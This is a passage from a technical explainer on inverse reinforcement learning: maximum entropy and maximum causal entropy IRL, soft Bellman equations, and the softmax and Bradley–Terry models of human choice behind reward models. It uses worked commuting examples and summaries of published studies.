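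Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end. One baseline always predicted the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looked for a reward function under which the observed routes scored higher than the alternatives by a clear margin. A third applied the softmax choice rule separately at each junction, valuing each turn by the best route that could follow it.

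| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax at each junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax at each junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

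Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning route costs, since the junction-by-junction model achieved most of it too. Compared with that model, maximum entropy increased shared distance by about one percentage point and predicted 165 more trips almost completely. The difference was statistically significant.

One softmax model divides probability among the options at each junction, and the other divides it among whole trajectories. Suppose the traveller's three routes had equal rewards, and the canal and hill lines shared their first mile. A softmax at each junction would first split probability equally between the coast route and the shared track, giving the coast route 50% and the canal and hill lines 25% each. The trajectory formula would give each route a third, however the tracks branch.

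The experiment tested the model's predictions but did not test whether the weights describe what drivers want. An omitted feature, such as a driver's familiarity with a neighbourhood, could affect the weights of features correlated with it.

Ziebart and colleagues also used the formula to infer where a driver was going. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be heading for the airport or the stadium. The only sensible road to the airport leads west, while the stadium has a direct road and a westward one that has a reward two points lower. Drivers going to the stadium then start west 12% of the time, and drivers going to the airport always do. By Bayes' rule, a driver who sets off west has an 89% probability of going to the airport. In a test with five possible destinations, the researchers used this calculation to predict where trips would end from the first part of the route.

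### What the entropy describes

The maximum entropy step produces a distribution over routes and a single set of reward weights. A common misreading is that it maximises entropy over reward functions and so returns a distribution over them. In the destination example, the distribution over what the driver wants comes from applying Bayes' rule to a prior over destinations.

The usual descriptions of the method make it easy to attribute the entropy to the reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) introduces the method as a way to find a "most non-committal reward function", although its own derivation optimises over distributions of trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), a paper on very large populations of interacting agents, more exactly describes the entropy as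 that of the policy and derives the reward from the constraint that features must match.

The difference matters when data are scarce. Suppose that the assistant sees 20 commutes, 3 of them by the coast, while another assistant sees 2,000, with 300 by the coast. Both get a weight of −1.04 for a change of trains and a fitted distribution with an entropy of 1.46 bits. The standard error of the weight is 0.63 for the first assistant and 0.06 for the second, but the method does not calculate these errors. The 1.46 bits measure only how unpredictable the traveller's next journey is.

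Bayesian IRL gives a distribution over reward functions by starting with a prior and updating it with each observed choice. According to Gleave and Toyer, by 2022 researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, while maximum entropy methods had scaled to much larger ones.

### When chance decides the outcome

Road networks are nearly deterministic, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Many other choices have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a traveller can take a slow train that always arrives on time, worth 0, or risk a tight connection that works half the time. Catching the connection is worth +4, because the traveller arrives early, and missing it is worth −4, so the risky option also has an average value of 0.

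To handle chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its chance events:

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / Z

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The slow train has a weight of e⁰ = 1. Trying for the tight connection has a weight of 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.3 if the traveller catches it and 0.5 × e⁻⁴ = 0.009 if they miss it. The formula therefore predicts that the traveller will try for the connection about 96% of the time, although doing so is no better on average than taking the slow train.

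The formula also implies that a traveller who chooses the connection catches it 99.97% of the time, although the real chance is 50%. It weights whole trajectories by reward, including events the traveller does not control, so it makes good luck more probable in the same way as a good choice.

Ziebart and colleagues knew that the formula was an approximation. They started from an exact version, in which all the chance events are drawn before the trip and the traveller picks a route with those results fixed. The traveller then takes the connection 98% of the time when it is going to work and 2% of the time when it is not. The average is 50%, but only a traveller who could see the future would behave this way. The exact version is also intractable in general, so they assumed that Z is roughly the same for all outcomes of the chance events. In this example Z is 55.6 when the connection works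 and 1.02 when it does not, so the assumption fails badly.

The error also distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose the real traveller is indifferent and takes the connection half the time. If the assistant uses the trajectory formula and fits one extra weight for tight connections, it must lower that weight to −3.3 to bring the expected share down from 96% to 50%. It would then conclude that the traveller strongly dislikes tight connections, and might stop offering them.

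Later work often attributes the problem to entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the entropy of the person's choices plus the entropy of the chance events, so, as Gleave and Toyer point out, maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra term "bonus entropy". The explanation is correct but covers only part of the error. An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If the connection's real odds stayed fixed and its value rose by 0.69, the traveller would take it 67% of the time. The rest of the gap, from 67% to 96%, arises because the trajectory formula also changes the odds.

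The 2008 formula remains in use, and not everyone mentions its flaw in handling chance. According to *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original method "handles expert suboptimality and environmental stochasticity" by modelling a full distribution over trajectories. It allows for imperfect choices, but the tight connection shows that it can be badly wrong about environmental stochasticity.

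### Conditioning only on the past

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected the 2008 maximum entropy model by requiring each choice to depend only on what the person knew at the time. Its mathematics comes from directed information, a measure that James Massey defined in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. In these channels, the sender sees what has already arrived and can adjust later messages, so inputs and outputs influence each other. Unlike ordinary mutual information, directed information separates the two directions of influence.

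Let S be the sequence of states and A the sequence of actions. The directed information from states to actions is

I(S→A) = Σ I(S₁,…,Sₜ; Aₜ | A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁) = H(A) − H(A‖S)

and the last term is the causal entropy of the actions:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

Each action is conditioned on the states up to that moment. The ordinary conditional entropy H(A|S) conditions on later states too.

Suppose the traveller takes the tight connection on half of all journeys, choosing at random. Someone who learns whether the traveller was early, late or on time can work out which option the traveller chose, so H(A|S) is zero and the mutual information between choices and outcomes is 1 bit. But the outcome came after the choice and could not have influenced it, so the causal entropy is 1 bit and the directed information from states to actions is zero.

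Ziebart and colleagues' new method maximises causal entropy over policies while requiring expected features to match the observed ones. It uses the true probabilities of chance events. With a multiplier attached to each feature, as before, the problem becomes finding the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, where the multipliers θ are the reward weights.

The solution works backwards from the last step. At that step, the person in state s chooses probabilities π(a|s) to maximise the expected reward plus the entropy of the choice. The penalty identity from the previous section, with a uniform reference and a weight of 1, shows that the best probabilities are proportional to exp(r(s,a)) and that the maximum is ln Σ exp(r(s,a)). This maximum is the value V(s) of being in state s. One step earlier, an action earns its immediate reward plus the average value of the states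 it may lead to. The same argument then applies, with this total in place of r:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Researchers call these the soft Bellman equations. The standard Bellman equations, which describe perfect planning, set V(s) to the highest Q(s,a). The soft version replaces this maximum with a smooth approximation.

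For the tight connection, Q is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0. The slow train also has a Q of 0, so the traveller takes each option 50% of the time. The older trajectory formula replaces the average in the first equation with ln Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)), which is 3.31 for the connection. The logarithm of an average exponential is never lower than the average itself, so the trajectory formula never undervalues a risky action and usually overvalues it. Ziebart and colleagues described this as the agent "paying" to ignore chance. Here the traveller gives up ln 2 = 0.69 points to turn an even chance of gaining or losing 4 into a near-certain gain of 4.

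| Rule | Value of the tight connection | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory formula | 3.31 | 96% |
| Trajectory entropy, with the real odds | 0.69 | 67% |
| Causal entropy | 0 | 50% |

When every action has a certain outcome, the trajectory formula and causal entropy give the same route probabilities. If the canal and hill lines share their first mile, the shared track leads to two routes worth 0 each, so its soft value is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The coast route is worth −1, so the traveller takes the shared track 84% of the time and then chooses each line equally often. This again gives 42% for the canal, 42% for the hill and 16% for the coast.

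The gradient is still the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, but the expected counts now come from following the policy in the real environment. The method also extends Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case guarantee to forecasters who must predict each action from the past alone.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two formulas in a simulated pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each move succeeded with a fixed probability between 20% and 100%. Each agent received a reward or penalty for sharing a square with each of the others. The researchers fitted both models to five recorded games and predicted the agents' moves in a sixth. They repeated this for six sets of success probabilities and rewards, and the causal model consistently predicted the moves better.

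In another simulation, helicopter controllers were trained on five clumsy attempts to hover. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no reward function could make clumsy flying optimal. The controller trained with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, as the theory guarantees, and often better.

The correction removes a bias towards risk, but it also assumes that people value a gamble at its average reward. A traveller who takes the slow train 90% of the time because they hate uncertainty violates this assumption. Unless the features include uncertainty, the fitted weights will misrepresent the traveller's preferences.

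Economists independently reached nearly the same equations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, and find the same softmax probabilities and smooth Bellman equations in both. The econometric models assume that people choose optimally and attribute the randomness to circumstances that the researcher does not observe, such as a sudden errand near the coast. Gleave and Toyer instead describe the entropy term as a way to treat poor choices as random mistakes. Route data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but an assistant that corrected the traveller's "mistake" would be unhelpful if the errand was real.

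### The KL version and its exact algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues returned to the 2008 formula because they thought that researchers had not yet realised its full value. Ziebart and colleagues had justified its treatment of chance with an approximation. Snoswell and colleagues showed that the formula is also the exact solution to a different problem. Let q(τ) be the product of the probabilities of the chance events in τ. The problem is to find the trajectory distribution p that minimises D(p‖q) while matching the observed features, and its solution is

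p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

This formula is the general solution for maximum entropy relative to a reference q, where q is the environment's randomness. Because q leaves out the probabilities of the person's actions, it does not sum to one and is not a probability distribution, but the algebra still works. The derivation also connects the formula to relative entropy IRL, a 2011 method that adds a baseline policy to the reference.

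The derivation is correct, but it does not solve the problem with the tight connection. The minimisation penalises departures of p from the real odds but still allows them, and with the same weights it still gives 96%. No policy could produce that distribution, because the choice of train cannot make a 50% connection work 99.97% of the time.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 method calculated the expected feature counts only approximately, which its original authors confirmed to them. They wrote an exact algorithm and tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent often slips in an unintended direction. After 50 demonstrations, the value of acting on the rewards learned by the exact algorithm fell short of the best achievable value by 55, summed over all the states. The shortfall was 634 for Ziebart's 2008 algorithm and 597 for a version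 from 2010.

However, the exact algorithm's shortfall in FrozenLake did not go to zero as the number of demonstrations grew. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to failed games in the demonstrations, since even an optimal player reaches the goal in only about 82% of games. When they removed the failed games, the shortfall fell to zero. This is what one would expect from a formula that treats chance outcomes as if the player had chosen them, because it counts unlucky games as evidence about what the player wanted.

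They also repeated the taxi experiment with data from Porto, using 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both achieved only about a tenth of the shared distance achieved by predicting the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm had done far better in Pittsburgh, perhaps partly because Ziebart and colleagues had considered only reasonably good routes. The Porto roads were deterministic, so its failure there must come from the approximate calculation rather than from the treatment of chance.

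### Neural reward functions

All these methods need someone to choose the features. A neural network can learn them instead, because the likelihood does not require the reward to be a weighted sum. For any reward R_θ(τ) that is differentiable in its parameters θ, the gradient of the trajectory likelihood is

∇L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ∇R_θ(τᵢ) − Σ P(τ) ∇R_θ(τ)

where τ₁ to τₘ are the demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum, ∇R_θ(τ) is just the feature vector, and this becomes observed minus expected feature counts again. With a neural network the likelihood is no longer concave, so training can stop at a poor solution. The guarantee that matching features earns the same reward also no longer applies, because it relied on the weighted sum.

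The second term takes the most computation. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic algorithm as a loop that finds the policy for the current reward, works out how often that policy visits each state, and then adjusts the reward. The simplest version goes through every combination of state and action at each step, which is impossible for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle.

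Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, one of the first neural versions, kept this loop and learned rewards in small grid environments from pixels. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel replaced it with sampling in guided cost learning, which they published in 2016. Their method draws trajectories from a policy and corrects for how often that policy produces each one:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R_θ(τⱼ)) / g(τⱼ)

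Here g(τⱼ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τⱼ, and M is the number of samples. If the policy picks the three commuting routes equally often, the terms are 3, 3 and 1.10, which average to 2.37, the correct value of Z. If the policy almost never took the hill line, a reliable estimate would require a huge number of samples. Guided cost learning therefore keeps training the sampling policy to earn a high reward under the current reward estimate, so that it produces the trajectories that contribute most to Z.

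Adversarial IRL (2018) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from a policy's, while training the policy to make them harder to tell apart. Gleave and Toyer show that the score inside the classifier converges to an action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), rather than its reward. The coast route has a reward of −1 but an advantage of −1.86, because the advantage also depends on how good the other routes are. Recovering the reward requires further assumptions.

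These methods scaled IRL to simulated robots with continuous movements. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers in 2024 fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The learned trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery improved the quality of the app's suggested routes by 16–24% worldwide.

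### Fraudsters and forbidden squares

Some recent work has returned to weighted sums because people can interpret the weights. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to people who try to pay with stolen cards. The fraudster responds to each successful or failed payment by switching cards, changing the amount or waiting. The researchers wanted to generate realistic fraud sequences for training fraud detectors.

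The reward is a weighted sum of features, including combinations of events such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection. Training alternates between adjusting the weights by the difference between real and simulated feature averages and training a policy to maximize that reward plus an entropy bonus for its choices. A separate fixed model generates the payment system's responses, so the simulated fraudster can influence them only by choosing a different payment. In this respect, the method follows the causal version rather than the trajectory formula.

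He and colleagues used data from the payment company Ant International on 26 million payments by 1.29 million users. They added generated frauds equal to about 2.5% of the training data and measured the share of all fraud found among the riskiest 2% of payments. This share rose by 1.6 percentage points for the company's main detector and 4.6 points for a detector that uses links between payments. It fell by 1.6 points for a third detector, which every method of adding data made worse, and hardly changed for a fourth.

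Training a policy to copy the fraudsters' actions directly, without learning a reward, lowered the main detector's area under the ROC curve by 0.14 points, while the full method raised it by 0.39. This area is a standard measure of how well a detector ranks fraud above legitimate payments.

In a 30-day test on live traffic, two detectors retrained with the generated data caught 3.2 and 2.8 percentage points more of the fraud within the same 2% screening limit. This amounted to 393 more fraudulent payments caught and $9,738 in losses prevented, a modest sum.

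The weights also helped identify a pattern of rapid retries across several cards for the same amount, often after rejections. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of the fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of the legitimate ones. This makes the reward useful to analysts, although nobody can check it against what the fraudsters wanted.

A single reward function describes a group poorly when its members want different things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tried to separate individual preferences from rules that apply to everyone. They tested their algorithm on a simulated six-by-six grid in which some agents prefer to walk on grass, others prefer rocks, and none can enter water. The algorithm received 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from each type of agent. It sorted them into two groups, fitted reward weights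 to each group with maximum entropy IRL, and looked for squares that seemed to be forbidden to both.

The algorithm correctly identified the water squares, but it also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because no agent had happened to visit them. In the trajectory formula, forbidding a square removes every trajectory through it, which reduces Z and raises the probability of the remaining trajectories. If nobody in the data visited the square, this can only increase the likelihood. Shah and colleagues' algorithm therefore stops adding forbidden squares when the gain in likelihood falls below a threshold.

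The same thing would happen with the three commuting routes. A traveller with rewards of 0, 0 and −1 has about a 3% chance of never using the coast route in 20 commutes. Treating the route as closed raises that probability to 100%, even though it is still open.

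## The softmax model of human choice

Maximum entropy IRL and the reward models behind chatbots both assume that people can make mistakes, but that a mistake becomes less likely the more it costs. The softmax choice rule turns this assumption into a formula. A person facing a set of options picks option x with probability

P(x) = exp(βV(x)) / Σ exp(βV(x′))

where V(x) is the value of the option to that person. If β is zero, the person picks every option equally often. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. The odds between any two options a and b are exp(β(V(a) − V(b))), so an option that leads by 1/β beats its rival 73% of the time, and a lead of 3/β raises this to 95%.

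With only two options, the formula simplifies to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(a) − V(b))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. To train a reward model, developers replace V with the output of a neural network and adjust the network to make the recorded human answers as probable as possible.

### Where the rule comes from

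The psychologist R. Duncan Luce based his 1959 theory of choice on an axiom now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. If a traveller takes the canal line three times as often as the coast route when the hill line is closed, that ratio must still be three to one when the hill line reopens. Under this axiom, one can give each option x a positive number v(x), equal to its odds against some reference option, and then P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(x′), where the sum runs over the available options.

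We can write any positive v as exp(βV) by setting V = log(v)/β. The exponential form therefore adds an assumption only when V is also defined independently of v, for example as the total reward of a route in an MDP.

Economists usually start from random utility instead. They assume that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that each utility is V(x) plus a noise term that the researcher cannot see. Bierlaire, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, lists the assumptions about the noise: it follows an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, it is independent across people and options, and its spread is always the same. If the noise has the cumulative distribution exp(−exp(−βε)), the chance that option a has the highest utility is

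P(a) = ∫ exp(βV(a)) exp(−z Σ exp(βV(x))) dz, for z from 0 to ∞

where z = exp(−βu) and u is the utility of a. The integral is exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(x)), which is the softmax rule.

People more often assume that noise is normal than Gumbel, but the choice makes little difference for pairs. If both models give the better option a 73% share, tripling its lead raises that share to 95% with Gumbel noise and 97% with normal noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's choice axiom, Thurstone's theory of comparative judgment*, proved that other noise distributions also agree exactly with Luce's axiom on pairs, but that only the Gumbel does so once people choose among three options. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons between two chatbot answers whether the noise is Gumbel, or whether the softmax rule would hold for larger sets.

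Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the softmax rule from the cost of processing information. They assume that narrowing down the possibilities has a cost that depends only on probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that reaching a less probable event costs more. The only cost that meets these conditions is −(1/β) ln p for an event of probability p. Narrowing four equally likely trains to one costs (ln 4)/β, the same as narrowing them to two and then to one.

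In this theory, a person starts with habitual choice probabilities p₀ and moves away from them only as far as the gain in value justifies. The cost of moving is the KL divergence from p₀, divided by β, so by the penalty identity the person chooses x with probability proportional to p₀(x) exp(βV(x)). An infinite β describes someone who always finds the best option, a β of zero describes someone who follows habit, and a very negative β describes someone who reliably picks the worst. (Rational inattention, a related theory in economics, puts the cost on paying attention.)

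Unlike the others, this route leads to the softmax rule only if p₀ is uniform. As in the earlier example of a reference policy, a traveller might take the express 80% of the time out of habit. If the scenic route is worth 1/β more to them, they will still take the express 60% of the time. An assistant that ignores habit would conclude that the express is worth about 0.4/β more, which gets the preference backwards.

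### Axioms for the entropy bonus

In the soft Bellman equations, having a choice is worth the average value of the options plus an entropy bonus. Random utility with Gumbel noise leads to the same value, because people pick the option with the highest sum of value and noise. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, gives the expected utility of the best option as (1/β) ln Σ exp(βV(x)), apart from a constant. This explanation counts the noise as part of what the options are worth, so it does not justify the bonus for an agent whose values contain no noise. When β = 1, the commuter with three routes worth 0, 0 and −1 gets an average value of −0.16, but the soft value of the choice is 0.86 because its entropy adds 1.02 nats. Standard expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized, values any lottery at its average utility and does not include the bonus.

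Pitis resolves the conflict by distinguishing random selection from choice. If a machine drew the commuter's route at random, the average would be the right value. A commuter who chooses the route could still change their mind, and Pitis assumes this freedom is valuable.

The derivation uses four axioms. The expected utility axiom applies only to plans in which all the randomness comes from the environment. Dynamic consistency requires that two plans with the same first step rank in the same order as their continuations. Pitis also assumes that the resulting Bellman relation still holds when the next state offers a new choice.

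The other two axioms, IIA and monotonicity, govern choices. The behavioural part of IIA requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference in their values. Its other part concerns value and is discussed below. Monotonicity requires that better actions be more probable and that improving an action never make the whole menu worse. Pitis proves that an agent's choice rule and values satisfy IIA and monotonicity exactly when, for some positive β, the agent follows the softmax rule, maximises average value plus entropy/β, and obeys the soft Bellman equations.

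The proof needs at least three actions. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an action that leads by d. With actions a, b and c, the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, exp(βd). With two actions there is no such equation to satisfy, so any increasing curve that treats the two actions alike is allowed, including the one produced by normal rather than Gumbel noise. Pitis notes that IIA therefore doesn't force the softmax form on the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF, although it remains a natural choice.

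The theorem relies most on the part of IIA that concerns value, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. It requires the probability of choosing an action to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that action. If the coast route closed, the value of the commuter's menu would fall from 0.86 to 0.69, a loss of 0.17. The theorem's formula, 1 − exp(−β × loss), then gives the coast route's share of 16%.

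Without this axiom, an agent could choose by the softmax rule and still value the menu at the average of its options. That combination breaks the axiom because removing one of several equally good routes leaves the average unchanged but raises the probability of choosing each remaining route. Pitis shows that two other assumptions could replace the axiom and lead to the same result, so the bonus doesn't depend on this exact one. But all three tie the value of a menu to choice probabilities, and none explains why being able to choose is valuable.

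Pitis proposes the axioms as rules for designing agents, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. As a description of people, the value part of IIA is odd because it makes having two identical trains leaving at the same moment worth ln 2/β more than having one, although few travellers would pay for the second.

### Ten paraphrases and one distinct answer

Identical options also distort the choice probabilities. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, of which ten are paraphrases of one another and one makes a different point. The softmax rule gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the distinct answer gets 9%. Deleting nine of the paraphrases would raise the distinct answer's probability to 50% without changing its quality.

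The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's theory in 1960 that is now usually told with red and blue buses. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus will not start taking the bus two thirds of the time when the company paints half its buses blue, although Luce's theory predicts this. The random utility argument fails here because the noise is not independent. For example, a bad mood about buses affects both colours equally. The principle of maximum entropy has the same weakness, because its probabilities depend on how people list the outcomes.

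A common remedy in transport economics is the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups. People choose within a group by a softmax with parameter β₁, and between groups by a softmax with parameter β₀ applied to each group's soft value, (1/β₁) ln Σ exp(β₁V(x)). For the 11 answers, the odds of choosing a paraphrase are 10^(β₀/β₁) to 1. When β₀ = β₁, this is the ordinary softmax rule and the paraphrases together get 91%. Their share is 76% when β₀ is half of β₁, and it approaches 50% as the ratio β₀/β₁ falls towards zero. The modeller must decide which options belong together and estimate how alike they are.

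Sorting options into groups is harder for movements through space, because there are infinitely many paths and they vary continuously. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) divide the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how many similar paths are available. Ten identical answers would each get a tenth of their usual weight, which restores the 50% share.

Bobu and colleagues compared the softmax rule with the similarity-based model on 77 people recruited online, who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left-hand path and three similar paths on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the left share should fall to 0.475/(0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 23%, while the similarity-based model predicts no change. Of the 37 people in this group, 41% went left, which differs significantly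 from the softmax prediction but not from the similarity-based one. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of the extra paths.

The correction also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the ordinary softmax, a path with many similar alternatives has a low probability even if the reward function favours it, so the robot treats it as weak evidence. The robot also gives too much weight to a path with few similar alternatives. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and estimated the softmax denominator from random samples of possible movements. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, with one demonstration and up to 100 sampled movements, the rewards inferred with the similarity-based model varied less from sample to sample. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary softmax gave more consistent results. They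 could not tell which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the true rewards.

### What "70% rational" could mean

Doubling every value and halving β leaves every softmax probability unchanged, since only the product βV appears in the formula. Choices can therefore identify the product but never β alone. Econometricians usually deal with this by fixing the scale at 1. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL, does this and warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing".

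How often a person picks the better of two options depends on both β and the difference in value between the options, so it is not a trait of the person alone. If a traveller picks the better of two itineraries 70% of the time, the softmax model implies that β times the difference in value is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. β could be 0.85 with a difference of one point, or 8.5 with a difference of a tenth of a point. If the difference were three times as large, the same traveller would pick the better itinerary 93% of the time.

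Measuring value in euros does not fully solve the problem. Offered two identical tickets priced five euros apart, one traveller buys the cheaper one 90% of the time and another 60%. The first traveller's β is 0.44 per euro and the second's is 0.08. The second traveller may be more careless or may care less about money, and these choices fit both explanations equally well.

Ratios of values, however, do not depend on β, because it cancels. If a traveller is equally likely to choose a slow train or one that is an hour faster but costs 20 euros more, an hour is worth 20 euros to them whatever β is. Differences in β can also be meaningful if the values stay fixed, for example when the same person answers the same questions at leisure and in a hurry.

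The scale also matters when developers train a model against a learned reward with a KL penalty. As Pitis points out, only the ratio of the reward's scale to the penalty's weight affects the result, so tuning both is redundant.

### Errors that repeat

The softmax rule treats each choice as an independent random draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people repeat their mistakes. In their example, a person walking to work has taken route A for four days although route B is shorter. If the goal is known, the softmax rule predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first.

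Their alternative applies the exponential formula to policies instead of trajectories. A person adopts policy π with probability proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, and then follows it throughout. Suppose there are only two policies, always taking route A and always taking route B, and that always taking A is worse and has a 27% probability. After seeing the person take route A on one day, the model predicts A for every later day. A softmax that gave route A a 27% chance each day would give four days of it in a row a probability of only 0.5%.

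This changes how much information repeated choices contain. The earlier figure of at least 13 answers to identify the traveller's objective assumes that slips are independent. If the traveller makes the same slip every time, repeating a question gives no new information, and an assistant that counts each repeat as new evidence will become confident in the wrong reward.

Computing the distribution over policies is difficult because a policy specifies probabilities for every state. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a policy. They rewarded it for producing policies that were successful and varied, and then trained another network to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones.

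They tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the softmax model was no better than random at predicting players' actions. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network directly on human play, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

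The softmax model failed partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, and a model could score well by predicting that. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the softmax model's predictions improved, but the other two models still did better. They gave the softmax model and the new model the game's true reward, and did not test whether the new model also improves reward learning, though they expect it to.

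### A different β for each comparison

Another response keeps the softmax rule but lets β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the person's situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each human judgement. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's chosen answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as fixating on the first diagnosis a doctor considered, and gives suspect answers a β close to zero. The estimate depends on the answer chosen, so a careful response to a misleading question keeps its full weight.

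They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the human labels, choosing the biased answer three times out of four. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a language model on it. The trained model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it did so about 1.7% of the time.

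Every fixed β fails because changing β for all comparisons mainly rescales the learned reward. The reward model still scores the biased answer higher, and training then pushes the language model to give that answer nearly every time, rather than three times in four.

A varying β can reverse the ranking. Let d be the lead of the biased answer in the learned reward, and suppose the biased labels get β_b and the sound ones β_s. For three biased labels and one sound one, the log-likelihood is

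L(d) = −3 ln(1 + exp(−β_b d)) − ln(1 + exp(β_s d))

Its slope at d = 0 is (3β_b − β_s)/2. Because L is concave, the sound answer ranks higher only if β_b is less than a third of β_s. With five biased labels for each sound one, β_b must be less than a fifth of β_s. Consistent with this, measured accuracy fell as the proportion of biased labels rose, from 82.7% with equal numbers of labels to 67.6% at three to one and 53.5% at five to one.

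The information that corrects the bias comes from the judge. On the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, accuracy improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human preferences to discount risks paternalism. They defend it on the grounds that psychologists have documented these particular errors for decades, but a judge that mistook an unusual preference for a bias would discount that preference too.

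### People who learn and people who forget

People can also choose poorly because they don't yet know what they like, as when someone new to a city tries out its railway lines. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person. It considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose in any way, provided that its average shortfall compared with always taking the best option shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the softmax rule on its current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values.

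An observer can learn only which option is best from a no-regret learner's choices. A traveller who takes the canal line every day has no regret whether the canal line is the only good one or all the lines are equally good, so no method can distinguish the two cases from these choices.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it makes worse mistakes less often. If the long-run shares of the three lines are 42%, 42% and 16%, the third line is worth ln(42/16)/β ≈ 1/β less than each of the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total estimation error over T choices grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per choice approaches zero. The observer must know β and a convention that fixes the overall level of the rewards. The results are purely theoretical, and similar guarantees for the difference between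 softmax policies are still conjectures. The extra information is also only as reliable as the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer.

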